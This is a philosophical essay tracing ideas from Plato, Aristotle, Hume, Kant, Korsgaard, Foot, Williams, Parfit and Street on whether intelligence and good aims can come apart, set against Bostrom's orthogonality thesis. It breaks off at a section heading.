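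Plato devotes a whole dialogue, *Hippias Minor* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), to the same idea. Hippias, a travelling teacher, thinks that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that these are opposite kinds of men. Socrates asks him who could lie best about three times seven hundred. The answer is Hippias himself, because he is excellent at arithmetic and could give a wrong answer every time he wanted to, whereas an ignorant man trying to lie might give the correct answer, 2,100, by accident. So the best liar about sums is also the best truth-teller about them. Socrates reaches the same conclusion about geometry and astronomy.

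This shows that the two abilities go together, but not that honest men and liars are the same people. We call someone a liar because he tends to lie, not because he is able to. Aristotle makes this objection to the dialogue in his *Metaphysics*.

Hippias protests that Achilles says false things without meaning to, while Odysseus does it deliberately. Socrates replies that this makes Odysseus the better man.

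1. A runner who goes slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who cannot go any faster. The same is true of a wrestler who lets himself be thrown, an archer who misses deliberately, and a doctor who deliberately harms a patient.
2. In general, then, a mind that does badly on purpose is better than one that cannot help it.
3. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both. So the abler and wiser soul is the more just.
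4. When the abler soul does wrong, it does so on purpose.
5. So the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias says he cannot agree with this. Socrates says he cannot agree with himself about it either.

One mistake is in the examples. Socrates also asks whether Hippias would rather have feet that limp on purpose or feet that cannot help it, and Hippias chooses the first. But Aristotle says that a man who limps on purpose is only pretending to limp. If he really lamed himself on purpose, he would be worse off, and so would someone who made his own character bad on purpose.

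The larger mistake is in the third step, which treats justice as a skill like archery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* observes that the argument requires good and bad actions to come from a *techne*, a teachable body of expert knowledge, and that Socrates doubts elsewhere whether virtue can be taught. The argument also requires people to do wrong voluntarily, which Socrates usually says nobody does. If he is right, the conclusion is harmless because it applies to no one. According to the encyclopedia, the conclusion follows from Hippias's beliefs but not from Socrates's.

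Stefou proposes another solution in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily*, arguing that the dialogue reaches the definite and unparadoxical conclusion that the just man is able to do injustice but refuses because he does not want to.

The choice between these two solutions matters for the orthogonality thesis. If nobody does wrong on purpose, then knowing what is right must be very different from knowing medicine, because anyone who has this knowledge uses it well. An intelligent person who learned what is right could not remain wicked. But if the just man differs from the unjust man only in what he wants, an unjust man could know everything the just man knows, and Bostrom could accept this solution without changing his thesis.

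Plato did not think skill was enough for virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics* (2003) notes that he often compares the virtues to the skills of a doctor or a pilot, but also insists that a purely "technical" conception of virtue falls short.

### Gifted natures and sharp eyes

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Socrates goes further and says that talent can make a bad person worse. He is explaining why so many people who take up philosophy turn out useless or wicked. The more vigorous a seed is, he says, the further it falls short of its proper growth when it lacks the right food, season and soil. Likewise, the most gifted souls become the worst under a bad education. He thinks great crimes come from strong natures that a bad upbringing has spoiled, and that a weak nature never does anything great, whether good or evil.

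Plato's comparison with plants is doubtful, since the most vigorous plants are often the ones that will grow anywhere. His account of how a gifted boy goes wrong is more convincing. The boy learns quickly, remembers everything and is brave, and he may also be rich, handsome and tall. His relatives and fellow citizens expect him to be powerful one day, so they flatter him. He hears crowds roar their praise and blame in the assembly and the theatre, and he comes to admire whatever they admire. He begins to think he could manage the affairs of Greeks and foreigners alike. If someone then tells him quietly that he has no sense, and would have to work like a slave to get any, he is unlikely to listen. The translator Paul Shorey thinks the model was probably Alcibiades, the brilliant Athenian general who fled to Sparta and advised the Spartans on how to defeat Athens.

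So Plato sees some connection between ability and goodness, since the people who do the greatest harm and the people who do the greatest good come from the same small group. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is only about what is possible. The thesis fits less well with Plato's claim that the philosophical nature loves truth, and that evils cannot follow where truth leads, only a sound and just character. The gifted boy can go wrong because he has started to follow the crowd instead of truth.

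In Book VII of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares intelligence to eyesight. He says the soul already has this sight, though it may be looking the wrong way, and he rejects some teachers' claim that they can put knowledge into a soul that has none, as if putting sight into blind eyes. The other virtues come from habit and practice, he says, but the power of thought never loses its strength, and it becomes useful or harmful depending on where it is directed. People known for being bad but clever see keenly whatever interests them, and the sharper their sight, the more harm they do. Socrates thinks that if these same people had been cut free in childhood from the leaden weights of gluttony and similar pleasures, they would have seen higher things just as sharply.

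This comes closer to the orthogonality thesis than anything else in Plato. The same power in the same person can serve opposite ends, and its strength does not determine which. But the comparison with eyesight limits the resemblance. When Plato's philosopher turns round, he sees the good, and Plato does not expect him to see it clearly and then go back to doing wrong. A doctor can use her knowledge for good or ill at any time, whereas the soul's sight can be misused only while it is pointing the wrong way.

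Scholars disagree about which part of the soul does the planning when appetite rules it. Hendrik Lorenz holds that appetite cannot work out means to ends, because Plato calls it "unreasoning". Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that it can, since Plato says appetite loves money as the easiest way to satisfy its other desires. Lorenz suggests that children pick up the love of money from stories that praise it. Bobonich answers that no such story would explain a desire to cheat on one's taxes, which makes money but which nobody praises. He also mentions ex-smokers, who can work out an elaborate plan for getting cigarettes and feel drawn to its first step while judging all along that it would be better not to smoke. He thinks reason can also plan for another part of the soul by adopting its goals, as when reason decides that some minor honour is worth giving up a great deal of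 money for. Whether appetite or reason does the planning, a person can be good at it without reason having chosen the goal.

### Aristotle's two words

Suppose that a daughter and a nephew both want an old man's signature. The daughter wants to get him the pension he is owed, and the nephew wants his house. Each has to choose the right moment, guess his objections and have the papers ready. They may do this equally well. What they share is cleverness, which Aristotle defines as the ability to do the things that lead to the target we have set ourselves, and to hit it. If the target is noble, he says, the cleverness is praiseworthy, and if it is bad, the cleverness is "mere smartness". (Another translation of Aristotle has "ruthless".)

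Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. It is the ability to deliberate well about what makes a human life good as a whole, not just about health or strength. Aristotle's example is the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. The nephew lacks this ability however well he plans. A clever bad man will achieve his goal by calculation, so in one sense he will have deliberated correctly, but he "will have got for himself a great evil". Aristotle takes having deliberated well to be a good thing, so on his account the nephew has not really done it.

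He also briefly answers the *Hippias Minor*. In an art, he says, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs unwillingly, but in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is no worse a pianist, but someone who betrays a friend on purpose is less wise than someone who does it by accident, because practical wisdom includes caring about the right things.

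Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because practical reasoning starts from a premise of the form "the end, that is, what is best, is such and such", and works out from there what to do. Only a good person can see which premise of this kind is true, because wickedness distorts our view of it. The nephew reasons faultlessly, but from a false premise.

Aristotle says that pleasure and pain distort only our judgements about what to do, and not, for example, the judgement that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. So a thoroughly corrupt man could be a first-rate geometer. Aristotle also says that Thales and Anaxagoras, who were not corrupt, knew difficult, admirable and even divine things but were ignorant of their own advantage. High theoretical intelligence can therefore exist without practical wisdom.

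If practical wisdom includes good ends, bad people lack it by definition. But Aristotle also claims that the bad man is *mistaken*, and no definition could settle that. Someone who denies that there is any fact about what is best for human beings will say that the nephew just wants something different. Even if there is such a fact, the nephew might know it perfectly well and not care. Aristotle has some room for a person like this, because he distinguishes practical wisdom, which directs action, from understanding, which is only the ability to judge. But he doesn't say that a wicked man could have sound understanding of what he ought to do, and his remark about distortion suggests that he thought this unlikely.

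It is also unclear where Aristotle thinks good ends come from. He says that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes us take the right means. This sounds surprisingly like Hume, because character sets the ends and reasoning finds the means. Yet in his discussion of deliberation, Aristotle also calls practical wisdom the true apprehension of the end, at least in the usual translation. The two remarks may be consistent if a good upbringing lets people see what is worth aiming at, and experience then teaches them to see it more exactly. But neither remark implies that a bad man could become good by getting better at planning.

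Complete virtue also requires practical wisdom. Children and animals can be naturally brave or gentle, but without reason these qualities can do harm, just as a strong body without sight may fall heavily. Socrates thought all the virtues were forms of wisdom. Aristotle says he was half right, since they all require wisdom.

### How much of the thesis is old?

Much of the orthogonality thesis is already in Aristotle if "intelligence" means cleverness. Bostrom defines the word almost as Aristotle defines *deinotes* (cleverness), and both say that such skill can serve good or bad ends. Aristotle also describes the opposite case, a well-meaning child who has good dispositions but no skill. His view implies that the thesis is false, however, if "intelligence" means practical wisdom. Philosophers still argue about which meaning the word should have, but Bostrom chose cleverness, so the charge that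 he was repeating an old idea has some force.

Both philosophers accept that a clever man can have bad aims, but neither makes the much more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal.

Plato separates cleverness from goodness even in the most talented people, since he says that the most gifted do the most harm. But he also thinks that a mind that knew the good would love it. A being that understood everything would know the good, so he would probably deny that the separation holds at every level of intelligence. Aristotle's view is easier to extend to higher intelligence, because he thinks more cleverness does nothing to correct a bad goal, and it is hard to see why a thousand times more would. But he does not consider the question. His practical wisdom is also wisdom about *human* goods. He says that what is good is different for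 people and for fishes, and that we call some animals practically wise when they show foresight about their own lives. So his argument that wisdom requires virtue covers human beings, and he leaves open what wisdom would require of a mind whose good was nothing like ours.

The goals are more limited still. The bad people in these texts want money, power, honour, pleasure or revenge, which nearly everyone can see some point in wanting. None of them devotes a lifetime of brilliant planning to something as pointless as paperclips. When Aristotle says of the end from which practical reasoning starts, "let it for the sake of argument be what we please", he only means that he won't stop to say what the best end is, though out of context the line could pass for the orthogonality thesis. His reasoner still starts from an opinion, right or wrong, about what is best, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine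 need not have one.

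## Can a fully rational person be bad?

Aristotle thought that a clever bad man reasons well from a false opinion about what is best. Since the eighteenth century, many philosophers have doubted that there is any truth about what is best. If a man wants to cheat his neighbours, knows the relevant facts and plans sensibly, it is hard to say what mistake he has made.

*Dismissive Replies to “Why Should I Be Moral?”* (Tilley 2009) describes such a man, Al. Al agrees that everyone has a duty to be fair, honest and cooperative, whatever they want. But he has no sympathy for other people and no conscience, and he doubts that he has any reason to change how he lives. He already knows that cheating is wrong, and he wants someone to show him that its being wrong gives *him* a reason not to do it. We can also suppose that Al's aims are consistent with one another and that he has no false beliefs about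 ordinary matters of fact.

(A motivational internalist will object that Al can't sincerely think cheating is wrong if he feels no reluctance to cheat. Tilley answers that we can put "think" in inverted commas. Al can tell right from wrong as reliably as anyone else, which is all he needs in order to ask his question.)

It doesn't matter much if nobody is quite like Al. Tilley (2008) points out in *Reasons, Rational Requirements, and the Putative Pseudo-Question “Why Be Moral?”* that the amoralist is an imaginary figure who is important because of the challenge he poses. Tilley finds the usual replies to this challenge "unsatisfying when they are modest and unconvincing when they are not". A modest reply shows that most people have good reasons to be moral, but leaves Al out. An ambitious one claims that reason requires everyone, including Al, to be moral.

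### Hume on what a passion could get wrong

David Hume's view implies that Al makes no mistake in reasoning. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that reason only works out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. Neither can motivate anyone by itself. A merchant who adds up his debts will act on the total only if he cares about paying them. Knowing that fire burns affects what someone does only if they mind getting burned.

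Hume also argues that a passion, his word for a desire or an emotion, can't be contrary to reason because it can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way and the world may be otherwise, but a passion doesn't represent anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does, and nobody can be mistaken in being more than five feet tall.

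Hume allows that a passion can seem contrary to reason in two cases. Someone may be afraid because they mistake the cat for a burglar, or may choose a means that will not work. In both cases the belief is at fault, and the passion usually goes away when we correct it. Otherwise, Hume thinks, no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, or what he knows to be his own lesser good to his greater. So for Hume, neglecting one's own future is no more irrational than robbing a neighbour. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot* explains that a view of this kind leaves open which aims people should have.

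Hume argues that some desires are so calm that we mistake them for reason, which is why reason often seems to oppose desire. When someone refuses a third drink, for instance, on his account their calm desire to feel well tomorrow outweighs a more intense desire for the drink.

Hume's comparison with height is not convincing. People are angry *at* someone and *about* something. If a woman is angry with her brother for breaking her vase, she seems to see him as having wronged her, and she may be mistaken. Hume could say that this belief only accompanies the anger, but it is not clear what would be left of the anger without it. His first argument is harder to answer, because anyone who rejects it must produce reasoning that starts from facts alone and ends with Al caring about his neighbours.

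### The sensible knave

Hume did not admire people like Al, and in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he considers what to say to one. His "sensible knave" thinks that honesty is usually the best policy, but he makes an exception when he can gain a good deal without doing much damage to society. His ambitions are more modest than those of the people Thrasymachus had in mind, who take over cities, and he is harder to argue with.

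Hume admits that it is difficult to find an answer that will convince someone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs one, but he offers a few considerations anyway. Honest people hate the thought of treachery, have peace of mind, and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction. Knaves intend to cheat moderately and in secret, but they tend to give in to some great temptation and lose their reputations. Even a knave whom nobody finds out has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and the beauties of nature, cost almost nothing.

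This is good advice for most people, but it is no use to Al. The warning about overreaching applies to knaves with poor self-control, and Hume has called this knave sensible. Peace of mind is a reward for people who have a conscience to trouble them. Hume says that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and he doesn't claim he can restore it. His theory predicts this, because if reasoning can only serve desires that someone already has, it can't make a person honest when honesty would serve none of their desires.

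### Kant's unconditional commands

Immanuel Kant thought that reason could do more. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he distinguishes two kinds of command. A *hypothetical imperative* depends on something a person wants. "Take the 5.15" is good advice to a woman who wants to be home for dinner, but she can ignore it if she would rather stay in town. A *categorical imperative* applies to her whatever she wants. *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, by the philosopher Philippa Foot, notes that Kant counted advice about one's own happiness as hypothetical, along with rules of skill. Kant insisted that moral rules were categorical. So for Kant, telling Al that customers will trust him if he is honest does not yet give him a moral reason.

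Kant needs to show that reason does issue commands of this sort. He argues, roughly, that a woman deciding what to do can't regard her decision as the mere effect of her strongest desire, since then she would have nothing to decide. She has to think of herself as free. But if she is free, she must still act on some principle, or her choices would be random. She can't take that principle from her desires, because then they would determine her choices and she wouldn't be free. Once we set every desire aside, all that remains is the idea of a principle that would be valid for any rational being. So a rational person acts only on principles that she could will everyone to act on.

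Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. His plan works only because other people don't do the same. If everyone in financial difficulty did, nobody would believe such promises and he wouldn't get his loan. Kant thinks the man is being inconsistent, because he makes an exception for himself that he can't justify.

Al can try to avoid this by describing his principle more narrowly. Perhaps it is to cheat only when he has no conscience and is certain nobody will ever find out. If everyone acted on that, promising would survive, because few people meet the conditions and nobody would notice the ones who did. Kantians reply that a person must test the principle he really acts on, and can't make one up to pass the test. That is a good answer to most cheats, but Al may really act on the narrow principle.

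A deeper problem is that a principle can be general without requiring concern for others. "Everyone has reason to look after himself" applies to all rational beings. An egoist can accept it, admit that his rivals have reason to outwit him, and still try to outwit them.

Kant also tells a story to show that thoughts of duty can move people. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines that a prince threatens to execute a man at once unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could. The story doesn't decide between Kant and Hume, because Hume's followers can agree that the man could refuse and say that anyone who did must have had a strong desire not to help kill an innocent person.

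By then Kant had stopped trying to derive morality from freedom, and called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason". Readers disagree about what he meant. In her introduction to the essay collection *Why Be Moral?*, Himmelmann (2015) describes Christoph Horn's suggestion that Kant's answer was close to the ancient view that moral action benefits us because it fulfils our true, rational nature. This is surprising, because Kant tried hard to keep morality and happiness apart. His answer would also face the same difficulty as Plato's, because Al may not care whether he fulfils his rational nature.

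### Korsgaard on valuing anything at all

Christine Korsgaard accepts that a principle can be general without being moral. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she tries to get from general principles to moral ones by showing that anyone who values anything must value humanity, meaning the capacity to choose one's ends by reflecting on them. We can set out her argument in five steps.

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason. A woman who wants to stay in bed can ask whether she should.
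2. She answers by relying on some description of herself under which she values her life, such as being a mother or a doctor. Korsgaard calls these descriptions *practical identities*. The woman gets up because she is a mother and the baby is crying.
3. She could give up almost any particular identity, but not all of them, because a creature that reflects can't act until it counts something as a reason.
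4. She needs such identities because she is human. So if she treats any of her reasons as good ones, she is treating her own humanity as valuable.
5. Reasons are not private, so she can't consistently value her own humanity and give no weight to anyone else's.

If Korsgaard's argument works, it applies to Al too. He wants money and treats that as a reason to act, so he already values his own humanity and must value his victims' as well. Most philosophers who criticise people like Al think such people could exist and would be missing something, but Korsgaard's argument implies that a fully coherent Al is impossible, because he contradicts himself whenever he treats his own aims as worth pursuing.

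The fourth step seems doubtful. Valuing something does not generally commit a person to valuing whatever makes her value it. A smoker values her next cigarette because she is addicted, but she may hate being addicted.

Korsgaard defends the fifth step using Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language. Suppose Al is tormenting a stranger, who shouts at him to stop and asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. Al can't help understanding the words rather than hearing mere noise, and if he would object in the stranger's place, Korsgaard thinks he must admit that the stranger has given him a reason. But understanding a reason is different from having one. A chess player can understand exactly why her opponent wants to keep his queen without having any reason to let him keep it.

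The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso may have a practical identity too, which requires him to be loyal to his gang and to kill people when it tells him to. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations are real in a sense, but that he would give up the role if he reflected far enough, because it is inconsistent with the value of humanity. Her reply therefore depends on her argument that the Mafioso must value humanity.

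Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) develops a related argument that draws heavily on Plato. She argues that to act is to turn oneself from a heap of impulses into a single agent, and that only principles everyone could share will do this properly. In Himmelmann's summary, this is like how a living thing keeps itself going by functioning well. But David Sussman, a contributor to the collection, suspects that such impersonal principles would leave a person without a character he could recognise as his own. It is also hard to see why only shareable principles could unify a person, since an embezzler who stops when he has enough for his retirement seems to be a single agent with a single plan.

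### The shmagent

Korsgaard's theory is a form of *constitutivism*, the view that some norms apply to us because of what it is to be an agent. Games are the usual model. Anyone who plays chess must try to checkmate the other player, because that is part of what playing chess is. A child who moves the pieces to make a pretty pattern is doing something else, rather than playing chess badly, and she has no reason to try for checkmate unless she has a reason to play chess.

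Enoch (2006) makes the same point about agency in *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose Korsgaard proves that agents necessarily have an aim that commits them to morality. Al can reply that he is instead a *shmagent*, a being almost exactly like an agent but without this aim. He still makes plans and steals from other people's bank accounts. If he asks why he should become an agent, telling him more about what agents necessarily do will not answer his question.

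Constitutivists reply that we can quit a game of chess but cannot quit being agents. They add that when Al asks why he should be an agent, his question is self-defeating, because asking for reasons is something agents do. Leffler calls this the standard reply, but argues that newer forms of the objection survive it. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, instead denies that Al needs a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give every agent reasons even if nobody had a reason to become one. This seems right, since a man who had no reason to become a father still has to feed his child.

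Both replies work only if we don't build too much into the definition of "agent". If an agent is anything that asks for reasons and acts on them, Al can't avoid being one, but it is not clear that anything moral follows. If an agent is by definition someone who respects humanity, morality follows, but then Al can fail to be an agent and go on asking questions and stealing. Korsgaard needs one definition that makes agency both inescapable and moral. Even that might not be enough, since *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy* (2019) raises the worry that constitutivism leaves us alienated from the moral norms it claims we must follow. Al might find that he has to obey a rule, much as he has to breathe, and still not see why it matters.

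Enoch believes in objective moral truths. He thinks constitutivists are wrong about where morality gets its authority, so Al could still have a reason to be honest even if Enoch's objection succeeds.

### Morality and etiquette

Philippa Foot first tried to prove Thrasymachus wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued in the 1950s that everyone has reason to want the virtues, much as everyone has reason to want working limbs. We depend on other people whatever our aims, so we benefit from being the kind of person who keeps promises. She knew that there are "tight corners" in which justice requires a great sacrifice, and at first she answered that we should judge the general disposition rather than the single act. She later changed her mind and gave these cases as a reason.

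Foot announced the change in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Kant had noticed that "you should keep your promises" applies to people whatever they want. Foot replied that the same is true of etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a man who thinks it is nonsense, but nobody supposes that he is irrational if he ignores it. So we can't infer that Al has a reason to keep his promises just because the moral "should" applies to him. She wrote that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

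Many people feel that they *have to* do what is right in some stronger sense. Foot suspected there might be no real thought behind this feeling. She compared it to that of a person who feels as if she is falling but does not believe she is moving downwards (quoted in Hauptli's 2013 teaching notes, *Foot's “Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives”*).

Foot still thought that facts about human life settle what counts as right and wrong, so she was not claiming that morality is a matter of convention, like the right way to answer an invitation. Unlike Hume, she also still thought it irrational not to care about one's own interests. This made her view lopsided, because Al would be irrational if he neglected his teeth but not if he robbed his neighbour.

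Foot did not think her conclusion was dangerous. Kant believed that without categorical imperatives we would all act from selfish motives, but Foot pointed out that people often care about the suffering of others, or about liberty and justice. She remarked that during the siege of Leningrad, it did not bother the citizens that only one another's loyalty, which they might not have had, stood between them and the Germans. The philosopher Nakul Krishna asks whether something so contingent deserves to be called morality. Perhaps it does, since the citizens of Leningrad held out. But Foot thinks of moral people as volunteers, and she has no argument to offer Al, who does not want to join them.

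In *Good Things*, published in the London Review of Books, Colin McGinn objects that he has a reason to do what will benefit other people even if he doesn't care about them. Foot could have answered in 1972 that McGinn only felt he had such a reason. But Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette doesn't prove him wrong. It shows that the *wording* of moral rules can't guarantee that they give everybody reasons, and leaves open whether something else does. To rule that out, Foot needed to assume that moral reasons depend on what a person wants.

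### Williams on reasons and motives

Bernard Williams defended a general version of this assumption in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. So what someone has reason to do depends on what he would want if he were not mistaken about the facts.

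Williams also includes a person's loyalties, projects and emotional habits, not just desires in the ordinary sense. He includes imagination too, because a person may lose interest in a plan when they vividly picture what it would be like. But Williams says a person has a reason to do something only if they could get to it by sound deliberation from what they already care about.

Williams argues that reasons must be able to explain why people act. If Al has a reason to be honest, it must be possible for Al to be honest *for* that reason. If nothing Al cares about would ever lead him to honesty, however carefully he deliberated, Williams can't see what it would mean to say that he has a reason to be honest. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in Henry James, whose family tell him that he must join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life.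 Williams thinks that if the family insist that Owen has a reason to enlist anyway, they are bluffing.

In a later paper, Williams discusses a man who treats his wife badly. We tell him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and he says that he really does not care. We can still call him selfish, hard and brutal, and all of this may be true. But if no amount of deliberation would make any difference to him, Williams denies that he is overlooking a reason. Al is in the same position. He may be thoroughly wicked and well informed, and have no reason to be otherwise. (Williams thought that this was rarely so clear in practice. Most people care about more than they admit, and telling someone that he has a reason to be kind may help to make it true.)

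Korsgaard had a good reply to this in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). Kant could agree that a reason must be capable of moving anyone who deliberates well. He would add that deliberating well leads everyone, whatever they cared about to begin with, to respect other people. Williams's argument rules this out only if we already accept Hume's view that deliberation has to start from some prior concern. So Williams has not refuted Kant, though Kantians still have to say what this deliberation would be.

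John McDowell objected that people can come to see reasons without reaching them by deliberation. A person may learn to hear what is good in twelve-tone music, and afterwards think that it was worth listening to all along. Similarly, Al might need a conversion, or a better childhood, to see moral reasons. This is close to what Plato and Aristotle believed about upbringing. McDowell's account explains how Al could be missing something, but it doesn't prove that he is, since people also acquire a taste for worthless things.

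### Foot's second change of mind

Foot eventually decided that she had been wrong to hold "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" (quoted in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, a post on a philosophy forum). She had insisted that moral judgements were objective, but her critics said that she brought subjectivity back in when she turned to rationality, and she came to agree.

Foot's friend Warren Quinn helped her see an alternative. Philosophers had usually begun with a theory of practical rationality and tried to show that good actions would pass its tests. Quinn asked why anyone should think practical rationality so important if it could be rational to do something despicable. Foot concluded that theories of rationality should themselves be tested against morality, and that something is wrong with a theory if it recommends shameful acts.

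Foot illustrates this in *Rationality and Goodness* (2004) with a real letter that a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents in February 1944. The authorities had condemned him and a friend to death for refusing to join the SS. He wrote that they would both rather die than stain their consciences. Foot asks whether he chose rationally. If rationality means satisfying one's present desires, it is hard to say yes, because he must have wanted very much to live. (Inferring from his refusal that he wanted to refuse even more would make every choice automatically rational.) If rationality means serving one's long-term interests, it is hard to see how dying served his. Foot thinks there is always some special pleading in appealing to the remorse he would have felt as an SS man. She would rather give up both theories than call him irrational.

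This moving example counts against the theory based on self-interest. It is less clear that it counts against Williams, because the farm boy cared about his conscience. The hard case for Williams is a boy who joined the SS cheerfully, cared nothing for its victims and felt no guilt.

Foot discusses such people further in *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Alex Voorhoeve (2009). Voorhoeve suggests that the narrower kind of rationality would still be important to anyone who had it, since it would help them get what they care about. This is a fair answer to Quinn, whose question has force only if we think of rationality as a kind of master virtue. But Foot has another argument, about a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years, although he does care about being well dressed at forty. Most of us would agree with her that he is being silly. If so,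 rationality sometimes requires people to take account of things they don't care about. Foot, who had held her opponents' view herself in 1972, challenges them to explain why rationality should require prudence but not justice or charity.

Foot's own answer comes from *Natural Goodness* (2001), which starts with plants and animals. We judge a living thing by what its kind needs. Owls need good night vision, so an owl that sees badly in the dark is defective. A male peacock without a colourful tail is defective because he needs it to get a mate, but a blue tit without its blue patch is only odd, because the patch, as far as Foot knows, plays no such part in the bird's life. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is also defective. Human beings need to look after their own futures and to rely on one another's promises. So a man who can't see his future health or another person's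 need as a reason to act has defective practical reasoning, in the same sense that the owl has defective sight.

On this view Al is defective, however consistent he is. Foot grants Voorhoeve that "irrational" may not be exactly the word for such a man, but insists that he fails to recognise something that is a reason. She doesn't think moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, since it may be reasonable to break a trivial promise in order to take a chance one has waited for all one's life.

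McDowell had already raised a difficulty in an essay written in Foot's honour. A wolf that acquired the power to reason might agree that wolves need to hunt together and still wonder why *it* should bother, when it could lie in the grass and eat what the others catch. Similarly, Al can agree that human beings need honesty, especially since he lives off honest people, and still wonder why he should be honest himself.

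Foot could reply that a human being who reasons like this is reasoning badly, because reasoning well includes giving weight to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that she does not start from a morally neutral, biological idea of flourishing. She says that someone who chooses not to have children need not be choosing badly, although an inability to have them is a defect. This saves her from some crude objections, but it means that Al could not discover his defect by studying biology. He would also need to accept some of her judgements about what makes a human life good. When Voorhoeve asks her whether practical rationality and wisdom are the same, she says they are "absolutely the same". So, like Aristotle, she would conclude that Al can't have practical wisdom, but nothing she says implies that he lacks cleverness.

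### Future Tuesdays

Foot's smoker ignores the distant future, which is a common failing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit introduced a purer case of the same failing, a man who never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used such cases to argue against the view that all our reasons depend on what we care about.

The man has no false beliefs. He knows that he will be the one in pain and that it will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and he doesn't think that Tuesdays are sacred or unlucky. His preferences are consistent, and deliberation would not change them. If Williams is right, he has no reason to avoid agony next Tuesday, and he has a good reason to choose it over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit finds this impossible to believe, because he thinks that what agony feels like gives anyone a reason to avoid it on any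 day. If Parfit is right, at least one reason does not depend on what a person cares about.

This is probably the best argument against Williams, because it requires no theory of human nature and no appeal to morality. But that also limits how well it applies to Al. The Tuesday man ignores his own pain because of a distinction that seems completely arbitrary, whereas Al ignores other people's pain because he does not feel it. Whatever we think of Al's reason, it is less arbitrary than a day of the week. Parfit did believe that other people's suffering gives us reasons, but he was more confident that the Tuesday man is irrational than that every wrongdoer is. He thought that when one act would be best for ourselves and another would be better impartially, we often have sufficient reason to do either.

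Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises her paper, she distinguishes two ways of understanding the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets having booked an agonising operation. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, so on Monday he may have to pay someone to drag him to the hospital the next morning. If we sense that something has gone wrong with him, we may be reacting to this conflict rather than to his indifference.

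If he stays indifferent all through Tuesday and does not mind at all as he lies on the operating table, he is probably not in agony, since minding is a large part of what agony is. The post argues for another reading. He might scream like anybody else and want it to stop, but still not wish that he had chosen the headache. Parfit seems to need a man like this, who is hard to imagine.

Street thinks this difficulty matters. Everyone we have ever met dreads pain whatever day it falls on, so if an acquaintance claimed not to mind pain on Tuesdays, we would rightly suspect that he was confused or would regret it. A being whose indifference really was coherent would be so strange and so unlike us that we should not trust our first reaction to him. But Street denies that he has missed any fact about what matters, because she thinks things matter only from the point of view of someone who values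 them.

Street's warning against trusting our first reactions to very alien creatures also applies to the sense that such a creature is making no mistake, so she has to rely on her general theory of value. It is still hard to believe that a man who is about to scream in pain has no reason to prevent it.

Street accepts that her view covers wicked people as well as strange ones. She discusses Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Unlike the historical emperor, who was human and no doubt wanted many things that conflicted with his cruelty, this Caligula has no conflicting desires. Street concludes that he has good reason to torture people and is not mistaken about anything. On her view, we still have every reason to lock him up, because we care about his victims.

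## Can anyone want a thing without seeing any good in it?

Gibbard's Caligula is horrifying, but we can understand his motive, because people enjoy having power over others and some enjoy it most when the others are in pain. The orthogonality thesis also covers goals that are merely pointless, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. Counting sand wrongs nobody, so a proof that reason forbids injustice would not rule it out. A brilliant planner who cares only about counting sand is odd because we can't see why he would bother.

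According to the doctrine of the *guise of the good*, people see some good in whatever they want or intentionally do. The good need not be moral. A thief sees some good in the money he steals, so the doctrine could be true even if many clever people were wicked. But if nobody could see any good in counting sand, perhaps nobody could want to do it. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, finds versions of the doctrine in Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas, Kant, and the twentieth-century philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

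### Nobody wants to be miserable

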